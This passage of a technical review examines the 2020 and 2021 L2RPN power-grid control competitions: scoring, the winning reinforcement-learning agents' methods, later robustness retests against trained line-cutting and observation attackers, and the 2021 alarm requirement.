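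Agent X's average also does not show which weeks it failed. The test had two weeks from each month, so its eight failures could be every test week from November to February, which would mean it cannot run the grid in winter, or they could be scattered over the year. The average also does not show whether a blackout followed an attack or began with an ordinary evening peak. That is a serious gap for a track meant to measure robustness to attacks, and only the record of the individual weeks can supply the missing information.

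The organisers also chose the weeks deliberately rather than drawing them at random from the year. According to the CodaLab page, they "cherry picked" weeks of different difficulty, and Marot and colleagues add that the weeks were meant to cover the range of problems that operators face, such as high demand or a surge of renewable output. This is a sensible way to compare agents, since weeks that every agent completes do not help to rank them. But an agent that completed 16 of the 24 weeks cannot be assumed to have a two-thirds chance of completing an ordinary week, and 24 weeks would be too few for a precise estimate even if they had been drawn at random.

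### Validation, testing and the time limit

The competition had three phases. During a warm-up from July to mid-August 2020, the organisers adjusted the simulator and the difficulty in response to feedback. In the validation phase, which ran until late October, teams could submit up to 20 agents a day and see how long each agent survived in each hidden week. In the final phase, the server ran each team's last submission once on new weeks that the organisers had selected in the same way, and this result decided the ranking.

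The separate test set was meant to catch overfitting, in which a team tunes its agent to the particular weeks it gets feedback on. This was a real risk because entrants made more than 2,700 submissions during the validation phase. UN-aiGridOperator, which had won the prize for openly shared submissions on the validation weeks, scored 10 points lower on the test weeks. The other leading teams kept their order and had similar scores in both phases, and Marot and colleagues take this as evidence that the evaluation was sound.

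The validation and test weeks came from the same statistical distribution, and the opponent attacked the same ten lines by the same rule in both. Comparing results on the two sets would therefore reveal an agent that had in effect memorised the validation weeks, but not one that had specialised in those ten lines, because that specialisation would help just as much in the test.

Agents had 30 minutes of computing time for all 24 weeks together, and an agent that took longer scored −100, the same as for an immediate blackout. The 24 weeks contain 48,384 steps, so an agent had about 37 milliseconds per step. According to CodaLab's page, a desktop computer simulates the spring 2020 grid, which is the same size, at 22 steps a second with Grid2Op's default power-flow solver and 618 with the faster solver that the competition used. At the slower speed, simulating the steps alone would take 37 minutes.

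An agent could check security by simulating the loss of each attackable line at every step, but the time limit restricts how many lines it can check. If one simulation takes about as long as an ordinary step, checking ten lines would take 13 minutes at the faster speed, nearly half the allowance, before the agent had compared any remedies. Checking all 59 lines would take 77 minutes. Omnes and colleagues hoped that an agent trained against the opponent would learn which states were dangerous, so that it would not need to simulate every failure while running the grid.

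### The adaptability track

A parallel track tested agents on changes in the energy mix instead of sudden failures. It used the full 118-substation grid, without an opponent, and the same scoring scale from −100 to 100. Entrants trained their agents on five mixes in which renewables supplied between 10% and 30% of the electricity. The organisers then tested the agents on four undisclosed mixes with 17%, 22%, 27% and 32% renewables, the last slightly outside the training range. The seven weeks that no agent completed all had 27% or 32% renewables. Three of them were probably impossible, because they began with several lines already overloaded and gave the agent no chance to prepare. Marot and colleagues recommended screening out such starts in future. The robustness track used new weeks for testing but kept the opponent that entrants had trained against, so no track tested agents on an unfamiliar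 pattern of line failures.

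## The 2020 winners, what they exploited and where they failed

A team from the Chinese internet company Baidu won the robustness track by 12 points. The competition's scale assigned 0 to the do-nothing agent's result and 80 to a completed week. Marot and colleagues count about 15 entrants above 25, which was roughly the score of the organisers' expert system, a program of hand-written rules.

| Rank | Team | Score | Main method |
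|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu | 59.26 | Neural network trained by evolutionary search |
| 2 | Huawei, with Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities | 46.89 | Neural network that first copies an expert system, then learns by trial and error |
| 3 | NARI, a power-equipment company in the State Grid group | 44.62 | Deep Q-learning |
| 4 | GEIRINA, the 2019 winner | 43.16 | Graph neural network |
| 5 | tlEEmCES, from Germany | 41.38 | Expert system without learning |

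The three leading teams had all reached about 45 points by the middle of the competition. Baidu pulled ahead only ten days before the end, when it changed how it trained its network.

### How the three leading agents chose their actions

The 36-substation grid allows 66,918 topology actions. If simulating one takes as long as an ordinary step, trying them all takes almost two minutes, even with the faster solver. The 30-minute limit would have allowed about 16 such searches in the entire test. Every team in the top ten therefore cut its list to 1,000 actions or fewer and checked its best candidates in the simulator before acting. The leading teams differed mainly in how they found those candidates.

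Baidu used simple expert systems to pick out about 1,000 actions. Its neural network reads the state of the grid and gives each action a probability. According to Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, the team's own paper, the agent simulates the 100 most probable actions and discards any that break the rules. From the remaining set A, it chooses the action that gives the lowest maximum line loading:

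a* = argmin_{a ∈ A} max_i ρ_i(a)

Here ρ_i(a) is the simulated loading of line i after action a.

This design makes training harder. Most deep-learning methods calculate how a small change in each of a network's weights would alter the result, then adjust the weights accordingly. In Baidu's agent, the simulator sits between the network's output and the final action, and the calculation cannot pass through it. The team used evolution strategies instead. It made many copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's weights and let each copy run the grid. It then shifted the original weights towards those of the more successful copies:

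θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σ r_i ε_i

In this formula, θ is the weights, n is the number of copies, ε_i is the noise added to copy i, σ is the size of the noise, r_i is copy i's total reward and α is the size of the update. If copies with a particular weight increased tend to earn more, the update raises that weight. Baidu's reward was how long the grid kept running.

The method needed about a million simulated runs to perform well. It used 10,000 runs for each of about 100 updates, and each update took about an hour on 500 processors. Marot and colleagues give a much shorter training time of 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of candidate actions. With only one, the agent performed about as well as earlier reinforcement-learning methods, and its results improved steadily as the number rose. Networks trained with more candidates still did better when all were tested with 100,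 so they had learned to propose better actions and did not merely benefit from more simulations during the test.

Huawei's team built its agent in four stages, according to the team's description preserved in *MORL Extension of PPO for L2RPN (Grid2Op)*, a code repository from the European research project AI4REALNET. A program called the Teacher simulated every action when the grid was in trouble and recorded the one that most reduced the highest line loading. After thousands of scenarios, the team kept the 208 actions the Teacher had chosen most often. Such a short list could work partly because most of the topology actions rearrange the same large substation. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at 97.9%.

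The second stage, the Tutor, runs the same search over only the 208 actions, and scored between 40 and 45. The team then trained a neural network, the Junior Student, to copy the Tutor. The Junior Student scored about 40. Its first choice matched the Tutor's in only 30% of cases, but the Tutor's choice was among its top twenty in 90%. The final stage, the Senior Student, started with the Junior Student's weights and improved them through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The Tutor's search covers only the next step, whereas the Senior Student learned from longer-term rewards and scored about 50 during development.

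The team excluded redispatching because it thought the cost almost always exceeded the benefit. But the competition's scoring favored modest redispatching, because a blackout cost far more.

NARI's agent used a version of deep Q-learning similar to GEIRINA's winning method from 2019. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) reports that the agent had a list of 885 actions, simulated the five with the highest estimated value and carried out the one with the best simulated reward. Separate rules reconnected lines and redispatched generators. The team's code repository, *NeurIPS 2020 L2RPN Comp An Approach*, describes combining several rewards as key to the method.

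All three agents intervened rarely. Over the 24 test weeks, Baidu's agent rearranged substations 299 times, NARI's 296 times and Huawei's 173 times, so the most active averaged about 12 changes a week. More than 70% of their interventions consisted of a single change. NARI's agent occasionally made as many as 15 changes in a row, while the other two never made more than five or six.

### How much learning added

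The fifth-placed team came within six points of Huawei without any learning, using an expert system that simulated a short, ordered list of actions and chose among them. Huawei's own entry on the adaptability track was an expert system with a list of 200 actions, and it came second with 49.32 points to Baidu's 51.06. Marot and colleagues conclude that these results limit how much machine learning can have added.

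On the robustness track, Baidu finished 18 points ahead of the best expert system. Marot and colleagues attribute about 10 points of Baidu's score to evolutionary training. The rest of the gap may be partly due to differences in the teams' action lists, hand-written rules or use of redispatching.

Lehna and colleagues later compared agents with and without learning more directly. They improved Huawei's Tutor by up to 27% without adding any learning, and gave the learning agent the same improvements. The two then performed about equally well, so the main benefit of learning in this design was that the agent found good actions with much less computing time.

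### Exploiting the grid, the simulator and the test

An agent can score highly by finding unused flexibility in the grid, by relying on a simulator more accurate than any operator's, or by adapting to patterns in the test. Only the first would certainly be useful to an operator.

There is good evidence that the agents found such flexibility. Chauhan and colleagues estimate that the do-nothing agent survives only about 24% of the test. When they reran the leading agents, Baidu's completed 16 of the 24 test weeks, Huawei's 13 and an expert system 6. Huawei's agent rearranged 20 substations, Baidu's 18 and NARI's 16, and some were used by only one agent. Several strategies could therefore keep the lines within their limits, and the solver checked each resulting flow with the equations that describe alternating current on real grids. Some of these configurations might still cause voltage problems,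 which agents did not have to manage in the competition.

All ten leading agents used the simulator, and Baidu's agent lost its advantage over earlier methods when it had only one candidate action to simulate. Using the simulator was legitimate, since the organisers supplied it and operators also test actions before carrying them out.

However, the competition's simulator was more accurate than a control room's can be, because it used the same line data and equations as the grid the agent was running. Its forecasts of demand and generation could be wrong, as an operator's can, but an operator also has to allow for faulty measurements and for differences between the computer model and the physical equipment.

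Nobody knows how much this accuracy raised scores, because the 2020 test never reduced it. A test like AI4REALNET's *grid2op scenario*, a later set of environments, could measure the effect. The scenario adds noise to the agent's observations on a 36-substation grid and suggests using different power-flow solvers.

The evidence on whether the winners exploited regularities of the test is mixed. Entrants knew which ten lines the opponent could cut, and Huawei's team used attacks to build its agent, running a second Teacher that deliberately cut lines. According to the *Teacher* documentation for CurriculumAgent, a software package based on Huawei's code, the program jumps to a random moment in a scenario, disconnects a line and searches all the topology actions for one that relieves the grid. Lehna and colleagues report that 62 of Huawei's 208 actions came from this Teacher, which imitated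 the opponent.

Nearly a third of the agent's actions were therefore chosen because they helped after a line loss. But if Huawei's Teacher cut only the ten lines on the opponent's list, an action that helped only after the loss of one of the other 49 lines was unlikely to be kept.

Chauhan and colleagues report that Baidu's agent redispatched extra power in March to survive some critical attacks, based on the team's earlier experience. It was also one of the few agents to use the calendar as an input. Operators also plan by season, but they draw on real years, while Baidu's team drew on simulated data with the same statistical distribution as the test weeks.

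Agents could have exploited the attacks' fixed length and daily frequency by choosing remedies that needed to last only four hours, or by dropping precautions once the day's attack was over. Published descriptions of the three leading agents mention neither tactic. The Baidu and Huawei networks also had no memory of earlier steps, so they could not easily tell whether that day's attack had already happened. Training could still have adapted them to four-hour attacks without anyone intending it, and the test would not have revealed this because its attacks also lasted four hours.

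Huawei's team acknowledged a risk of overfitting, but tests by Chauhan and colleagues are only weak evidence of it. On another set of 24 weeks with the same kind of opponent, Huawei's agent scored 3.96 and did not complete a single week. All entrants had received those weeks in the starting kit, so overfitting would not easily explain the failure. The do-nothing agent scored 0.34 on the same weeks, and on spring scenarios without attacks the two were again almost level, at 51.1 and 50.09. Omnes and colleagues had earlier found Huawei's agent far ahead of the do-nothing agent in the spring environment. The near-equal scores suggest that Huawei's agent hardly acted in the tests by Chauhan and colleagues, and it may not have been running properly.

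### The December week

Marot and colleagues examined one December week in detail because Baidu's agent lasted longer than its rivals that week but still blacked out the grid. At 6 a.m. on 11 December, the opponent's third attack of the week cut a very-high-voltage line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the grid. The power shifted to smaller lines, overloading some and leaving others with little spare capacity, while demand kept rising until 10 a.m.

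During those four hours, Baidu's agent took about 20 actions across seven substations, more than it usually took in a week. It combined some of them into sequences of three to five. A sequence of five takes at least 20 minutes, longer than an overloaded line stays connected, so the intermediate configurations also had to keep the grid running. They did, and no other agent survived the attack. A later attack, which the organisers thought a human could most probably have dealt with, caused a blackout.

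They nevertheless described some of the agent's sequences as "super-human" because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The number of possible sequences supports this reasoning. A list of 1,000 actions gives a billion sequences of three and a million billion sequences of five, counting repeats.

The agent chose one action at a time by simulating 100 candidates a single step ahead, so it did not search through these sequences either. Any longer foresight came from its training. Baidu's team may also have written some of the sequences by hand. Chauhan and colleagues report that the team had programmed fixed sequences at three substations for use during heavy overloads. Marot and colleagues do not distinguish these from the actions that the network proposed in December.

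"Superhuman" also implies a comparison with human operators, which the organisers did not make because no operator ran the same week under the same rules. An operator might have lost the grid at six in the morning, or might have paid for redispatching the day before and avoided the worst overloads. The opinion that a human could have survived the final attack is also untested.

The word may fit how quickly the agent found a way through a severe failure, but it does not fit the agent as an operator. An operator has to survive the easier attacks too, and customers lost power that week in any case. The organisers concluded that such an agent was better suited to assisting operators than to replacing them. In the slides *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, Marot (2022) still described the agents as far from near-perfect and expected that operators would not trust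 them to run a grid alone.

### Which weeks could an agent have completed?

There were nine weeks, out of the competition's 24, that no leading agent completed. Most were in the colder months, when demand is high. Chauhan and colleagues count 16 completed weeks for Baidu's agent, more than the 15 this leaves, but their count comes from a later run, and random attacks can change a week's result. Marot and colleagues examined how the agents failed in the nine weeks and judged whether a remedy was still available.

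| Organisers' judgement | Number of weeks | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, but feasible with topology actions alone | 4 | January, April, October, November |
| Feasible only if the agent also used redispatching | 3 | February, March, December |
| Nearly impossible with the actions allowed | 2 | November, December |

The organisers thought an agent would have needed voltage control or the ability to disconnect some customers to get through the two nearly impossible weeks, but the competition allowed neither.

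One of these two is the December week described above, yet the organisers also wrote that a human could probably have solved the attack that ended it. Their statements contradict each other unless they imagined a human with the extra remedies or expected the grid to fail later in the week anyway.

The sorting is also uncertain because it is based on the situation in which an agent failed, which the agent had helped to create. Its earlier actions determined how the grid was connected and influenced which line the opponent was likely to cut. An agent that had no way to save the grid in the evening might have been able to save it easily that morning.

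PowRL, an agent built by Chauhan and colleagues, may have completed a week that the organisers had considered nearly impossible. Using only topology actions, it finished a December week with one of the strongest attacks, where the agents of Baidu and Huawei had both failed. Chauhan and colleagues label the weeks differently from the organisers, so it is unclear whether this was one of the weeks the organisers meant.

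The scoring scale does not show which weeks a real agent could complete. Under CodaLab's rules, an agent earns 80 points for matching a theoretical controller whose lines stay connected even when overloaded. That controller completes every week by definition, including any that a real agent could not. According to the rules, some of the theoretical controllers behind the scale might not be feasible in practice.

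The missing information changes how good the scores look. Suppose each completed week earns 80 points and each failed week earns none. A perfect agent would average 80 if every week were possible, but 73.3 if two were impossible. Baidu's score of 59.26 would then be 14 points below the best possible result instead of 21. Without redispatching, an agent would fail three more weeks and could average at most 63.3. Huawei's 46.89 is 33 points below 80 but 16 below that limit. These figures are rough because agents also earned partial credit for failed weeks.

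A low score can therefore call for different responses, depending on its cause. If a remedy existed and the agent missed it, its developers should improve the agent. If the remedy was redispatching and the agent could not use it, they should give it that option. If no remedy existed, further training won't help, and the operator may need a stronger grid or an earlier warning. The average score does not separate these cases. This problem grows as a test includes more severe contingencies, because more of the blackouts may be unavoidable, and unavoidable blackouts do not help distinguish a well-prepared agent from a poor one.

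In 2019, the organisers had estimated the upper limit on performance with an oracle that knew each scenario in advance. On the larger grid, they considered it almost impossible to identify the best response because there were too many combinations of actions, so they estimated what was feasible from the best agents' results. A week that any agent completes is possible under the attacks that agent faced, but there may still be a solution when every agent fails.

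## The 2020 agents retested against other line losses

During the competition, each agent faced only the kind of attacks its team had been able to prepare for. Later experiments tested the same agents under different failures, or measured how well the agents had prepared for a failure instead of how long they survived.

### The same agents with and without attacks

Omnes and colleagues, who had designed the opponent, ran the three leading agents from the robustness track in two settings, that track and the spring 2020 competition, which had no attacks. They added zenghsh3, an agent from the spring competition, and two baselines, one that does nothing and one that only reconnects lines. According to L2RPN's results page, zenghsh3 had finished second in the spring, close behind KAIST's agent. Marot and colleagues note that zenghsh3 also came from Baidu.

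| Agent | Competition it entered | Score without attacks | Score with attacks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Late 2020 | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
| Huawei | Late 2020 | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| NARI | Late 2020 | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| zenghsh3 | Spring 2020 | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| Reconnect-only baseline | None | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |
| Do-nothing baseline | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

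The spring agent lost two thirds of its score when the attacks began, and Baidu's later agent lost a seventh. With attacks, the spring agent's lead over the baseline that only reconnects lines fell from 32 points to 8.

The points lost are only a rough measure of harm, because zero in each column is the do-nothing agent's score in that setting, and that agent tends to fail sooner when lines are attacked. An agent that fails at the same moment in both settings can therefore score higher in the one with attacks. Huawei's agent scored 52.42 here but 46.89 in the competition's final test, so a gap of five points between two agents may be due to chance.

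Omnes and colleagues suggest that training against the opponent made the later agents more robust. The best evidence for this is that their leads over the spring agent were larger under attack. Baidu's lead was 13 points without attacks and 42 with them, Huawei's rose from 6 to 33, and NARI's from 16 to 26. Practice against attacks would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement in the agents, if better agents outperform others mainly on harder problems.

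The later agents differed from the spring agent in other ways. Their teams had several more months and received feedback on thousands of submissions, all tested under attack. Baidu's team had introduced evolutionary training and a search over 100 candidate actions. The later agents could also redispatch generators, which Marot and colleagues considered "most likely necessary" in the hardest weeks. It is unclear whether the spring agents had that option, but redispatching cannot explain the whole difference, because Huawei's team chose not to use it and its agent still beat the spring agent by 33 points under attack.

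NARI's result is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its team had the same access to the opponent as the other two teams, but its agent lost 29 points. The agent scored highest of all without attacks but lowest of the three later agents with them, so anyone choosing an agent by its score without attacks would have picked the wrong one. Omnes and colleagues had expected the drop because the agent had already failed one spring scenario and owed its high score without attacks to low energy losses.

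Omnes and colleagues had only one strong spring agent to compare, so they wrote that they could not fully conclude that training against attacks was the cause. Marot and colleagues later reprinted the table without that caution and credited the opponent with producing more robust and better agents. The data support the weaker claim that agents built for a competition with attacks coped better with those attacks than one agent built for a competition without them.

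*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment, which trained each of three agent designs five times with an opponent and five times without. It counted the training steps an agent needed before it could complete a given attack-free week and never fail it again. For one design, this took an average of 500,000 to 780,000 steps without an opponent, depending on the week, and 100,000 to 130,000 with one. Training with an opponent therefore helped even in weeks without attacks. However, the experiment used a five-substation grid that Grid2Op's documentation calls "totally fictive, not representative of anything", so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger grids.

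### The N-1 reward

A competition score depends on the few attacks that happen to occur in a week. Omnes and colleagues designed a second test that checks how well the grid is prepared for an attack at every moment. They ran the agents through the 24 test weeks with the opponent switched off. At each step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines in turn, without letting the agent respond. A line received a stability score S of 1 if its loss caused no overload and 0 if it did. The simulated losses did not affect the actual run.

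They combined the ten scores into a single number, the N-1 reward:

R_t = Σ_j w_j · S_(j),t, with w_j = exp(−λ · (j − 1) / (n − 1))

Here n is the number of attackable lines, S_(1),t is the lowest of the n scores at step t, S_(2),t is the next lowest, and so on. The lines whose loss would cause an overload therefore receive the largest weights. The parameter λ sets how quickly the weights fall. All lines count equally if λ is zero, and only the worst line counts if λ is very large. Omnes and colleagues chose a value that puts 95% of the weight on the worst 20% of losses.

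With ten lines, the worst 20% are the worst two. Each weight is then about 0.22 times the one before it (λ ≈ 13.5). Dividing the weights by their sum makes a fully prepared grid score 1 and gives the worst line 78% of the weight, the second worst 17%, and the other eight lines a combined 5%. The table compares this with the two simpler ways of combining the scores.

| Lines whose loss would cause an overload | Equal weights | Worst case only | N-1 reward, normalised |
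|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Weighting all lines equally makes a grid with one dangerous line look almost safe, although losing that line could start a cascade. The worst-case measure is the same for one dangerous line as for ten, so an agent gets no credit for reducing the number from five to one. The N-1 reward falls between these two measures, but much closer to the worst case. It differs greatly between zero dangerous lines and one, but barely between three and ten.

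Different patterns of risk can still produce the same average reward over time. An agent could average 0.22 because exactly one line is dangerous all week, or because the grid is fully prepared for 22% of the week and has several dangerous lines for the rest. The measure also ignores severity, since a loss that pushes one line 1% over its limit scores zero, the same as a loss that overloads half the grid.

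The main advantage is that each run provides more information. The opponent attacks about seven times in a completed week, while the N-1 reward checks ten possible losses at each of 2,016 steps, for a total of 20,160 checks. Evaluators therefore do not have to wait for a rare failure to find out whether the grid would have withstood it. But the checks are not independent, since the grid hardly changes between five-minute steps. Omnes and colleagues call their confidence intervals negligible because they have so many observations, but this overstates the precision of the results, since the observations come from only 24 different weeks.

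### Prepared agents and agents that recover

Baidu's agent earned a clearly higher N-1 reward than the others, at every time of the week and in almost every one of the 24 weeks. Huawei's and NARI's agents scored about the same as the baseline that only reconnects lines, although they had outscored it by 42 and 34 points under attack. The spring agent scored slightly below all the others, including that baseline, in almost every week.

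The reward tended to fall as demand rose, because heavily loaded lines have less spare capacity to carry the power from a failed line. In several high-demand weeks, no agent kept the grid prepared for long.

These results are compatible with the competition scores because the two tests measure different abilities. In the three-line grid, the corrective operator who sends 200 MW to the city fails the N-1 check at every step, because losing A would overload B. But if A fails, the operator can split the city's substation in time, complete the week and earn about 80 points in the competition.

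The preventive operator, who keeps the flow at 170 MW, passes the check for all three lines. But the check covers only the moment after the loss, and an attack lasts four hours. If the city's demand rises by 10% during that time and the local generator stays at 30 MW, B has to carry 95 MW, 6% more than its limit. The operator then has to find a remedy, even though the grid was prepared when A failed. The N-1 reward therefore measures the instantaneous form of the problem repeatedly but leaves out part of the continuous form.

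Omnes and colleagues think that Huawei's and NARI's agents relied mostly on recovery. This is plausible, since the agents must have gained their points under attack somehow, but the experiment did not measure recovery directly. Omnes and colleagues also do not explain how they averaged the steps after an agent lost the grid, which could affect the comparison. If they left those steps out, a weak agent's average would omit the difficult hours it never reached, and the baseline would look better than it should.

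An agent's actions can also leave the grid less prepared for the next failure, as splitting the substation does in the three-line example. An agent that often makes such changes may survive well and still leave the grid less prepared than an agent that keeps the original layout. This might explain why the spring agent ranked below a baseline that never rearranges a substation.

It is less clear why Baidu's agent was so well prepared. Omnes and colleagues believe the opponent helped, but Huawei's and NARI's teams had the same opponent and their agents became only slightly better prepared, so practice against attacks was not enough. Baidu's agent also chose the candidate action that gave the lowest maximum line loading, as Zhou and colleagues describe, and this tends to leave spare capacity on the busiest lines. Its use of redispatching may also have helped. The experiment cannot separate these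 influences.

Omnes and colleagues also looked at the ten lines separately. Losing any one of them was less likely to cause an overload when Baidu's agent ran the grid than when the reconnect-only baseline did. They conclude that the agent was robust "in the whole grid", but their evidence covers only the ten lines that the opponent attacked, which Baidu's team had known about for months. The experiment did not simulate the loss of any of the grid's other 49 lines. They list a larger set of attackable lines and a measure of corrective behaviour as future work.

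Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came closer to a systematic test of recovery, though they used their own agent. They tested it on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, cutting every combination of one to five lines, 21,699 in all. They also raised demand by 25% and added an opponent that kept cutting heavily loaded lines. On their measure of survival, the agent averaged 95.1 after one initial loss and 99.1 after five, compared with 70.2 and 0.9 when no agent acted.

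The coverage is impressive, but the results are odd, because a grid missing five lines should be harder to run than a grid missing one. Peter and Korkali do not explain the increase. They also compared the agent only with having no agent. A baseline that only reconnects lines would have shown how much of the gain came from reconnection.

### Attackers trained against a particular agent

After the winning teams released their agents, other researchers could train the kind of opponent that Omnes and colleagues had not tried to train. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) kept a winning agent fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker observes the grid and chooses a line to cut. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so it learns which cuts reduce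 the agent's reward the most.

They limited the attacker to one cut every 50 steps, or just over four hours, and to about a sixth of the lines. They excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout from its targets, since no agent could have survived those attacks. They then tested KAIST's agent, the spring 2020 winner, and Baidu's agent, the winner of the robustness track, on ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days. For comparison, they used an attacker that picked lines at random and a weighted version based on the competition's opponent. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout.

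| Attacker | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | Baidu, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Weighted random | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Trained against the agent | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Without attacks, Baidu's agent completed every scenario. Against the trained attacker it lasted 35 minutes on average, so a single cut usually caused a blackout. Pan and colleagues had already excluded lines whose loss blacks out the grid at once, but the attacker still found a combination of line and moment from which this agent did not recover.

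On the larger grid, KAIST's agent survived about four hours when lines were cut at random and about three when a trained attacker chose the cuts. The agent had never needed to handle sudden line losses in the spring competition, and it could handle hardly any of them. An evaluator could discover this with random cuts alone.

Baidu's agent did surprisingly badly under random attacks. It lasted less than 13 hours against the weighted attacker, although it had completed most of the competition's weeks against a similar one. The most obvious difference is that Pan and colleagues allowed nearly six attacks a day instead of one. If each attack also lasted four hours, a line would have been out almost continuously, leaving the agent little time to restore a safe configuration between attacks. Pan and colleagues do not list the lines they attacked, so some of them may also have been unfamiliar to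 the agent.

The benefit of training may also have been specific to the opponent. Baidu's agent lasted about 50% longer against weighted attacks, the kind used in its competition, than against uniformly random ones. KAIST's agent, which had not trained against either kind, did no better against weighted attacks than against random ones.

### What an attacker learns

An attacker trained against one agent might learn only that agent's peculiarities, so Pan and colleagues tested each attacker against agents it had not trained against. They added a simpler deep Q-learning baseline and Nanyang, the agent that came third in spring 2020. The table again shows how many steps each agent survived on the 36-substation grid.

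| Attacker | KAIST | Nanyang | Deep Q-learning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| Trained against KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Trained against Nanyang | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| Trained against the baseline | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The attacker trained on KAIST's agent was effective against all three agents. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical to the grid, and that keeping an agent's code secret would not protect that agent. Anyone with another strong agent could train an attacker on it and then use that attacker against the secret one.

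That attacker also did more damage to Nanyang's agent than the one trained specifically against it, which the agent had survived for 186 steps. The specialised attacker had therefore missed the worst attacks. The result of such a test depends on the attacker's skill as well as the agent's, so although a blackout proves that the agent has a weakness, survival may only mean that the attacker failed to find one. An evaluator who used only the attacker trained on the baseline would have concluded that KAIST's agent could last a day and a half, but a better attacker stopped it in an hour and a half.

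The ranking of the agents also changed. KAIST's agent lasted much longer than Nanyang's without attacks but failed much sooner against the strongest attacker. Pan and colleagues suggest that Nanyang's agent benefited from combining two agents and choosing between their actions, but did not test this.

### Whether retraining helped

Pan and colleagues then retrained KAIST's agent separately against three attackers. They first trained it for 100 rounds without attacks, because training from scratch under attack proved difficult, and then for another 100 with one attacker, whose behaviour stayed fixed. They tested each version against all the attackers.

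| Attacker used in training | Steps without attacks | Steps under random attacks | Steps under weighted attacks | Steps under the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against random or weighted attacks helped the agent somewhat against attacks of those kinds, but it lasted no longer than before against the trained attacker. The competition's opponent chose its attacks by weighted random draw, so practicing against it can improve an agent's competition score while leaving the agent just as vulnerable to well-chosen line cuts.

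Training against the trained attacker worked much better. The agent lasted about seven times as long against that attacker, and several times longer against the random and weighted attacks, which it had not met in training. It completed all ten scenarios when there were no attacks. Extra training time alone cannot explain these gains, because the versions trained against random and weighted attacks also had 100 extra rounds. This is stronger evidence for adversarial training than the comparison between the spring and late 2020 agents, because only the attacks changed and the agent's design stayed the same.

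The retrained agent was still far from robust. Against the trained attacker, it blacked out the grid after about 28 hours on average and scored −39. Pan and colleagues defined zero as the do-nothing agent's score on an undisturbed grid. They kept that zero point fixed when attacks began, whereas the competition's zero point moved.

Pan and colleagues also tested the retrained agent against the attacker used in its training, which had learned to exploit the old version. A new attacker trained against the retrained agent might find different weaknesses. They left repeatedly retraining the agent and attacker in turn for later work, partly because earlier research in other settings had found that this converges slowly. They retrained only KAIST's agent, so it is unknown whether the method would also have helped Baidu's much stronger one.

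### Attacks on what the agent observes

An attacker can also leave the lines alone and falsify the agent's measurements. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested this on a 14-substation grid with CurriculumAgent, the software based on Huawei's 2020 code. They compared three sources of error over 35 runs of up to four weeks:

- Random errors imitated faulty equipment. A reading dropped to zero or became inaccurate, for half an hour on average.
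- A second program changed readings by up to 10% at every step, so as to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive.
- A trained attacker chose when to interfere. It could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or change readings by up to 10% to steer the agent towards a particular action.

The agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time in most tests with the first two. It kept less than 90% when a new random error could begin at every step. Under the trained attacker, both measures fell below 30%.

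The trained attacker changed 53 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, while random errors changed 34 at their highest rate. That difference of about 60% does not fully explain why the attacker did far more harm. The attacker probably also chose the moments when a wrong action mattered most, and its ability to corrupt several readings at once may have contributed.

Random errors can make an agent take unnecessary actions even when they do not cause a blackout. Tjhay and colleagues found that the reward per action fell sharply under such errors because the agent intervened more often to achieve a similar result. A survival score would not reflect these extra actions, although every unnecessary switch on a real grid causes wear and carries some risk. Tjhay and colleagues did not retrain the agent, so their experiment does not show whether training would help against false measurements as it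 did against line cuts.

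## The 2021 competition, in which agents had to warn before failing

Baidu's agent had completed about two thirds of the 2020 test weeks, far too few for a grid operator to leave it in charge. For the 2021 edition, RTE and its partners therefore also asked agents to send an alarm to an imaginary operator when they expected to lose control. Agents still had to run the 36-substation grid through 24 test weeks under attack. Marot and colleagues reasoned that operators could still trust an imperfect agent if they knew when to take over.

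No one responded to the alarms, and they had no effect on the simulated grid. The competition therefore tested whether an agent could predict its own failures, but not whether an operator could have prevented them in the time available.

About 100 people entered. According to CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), the server tested each team's last working submission once, on private data, in October. The total combined two scores:

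Score = 0.7 × operating score + 0.3 × alarm score

The operating score used the 2020 scale, on which the do-nothing agent earns 0 and a completed week about 80.

### Attacks at random times

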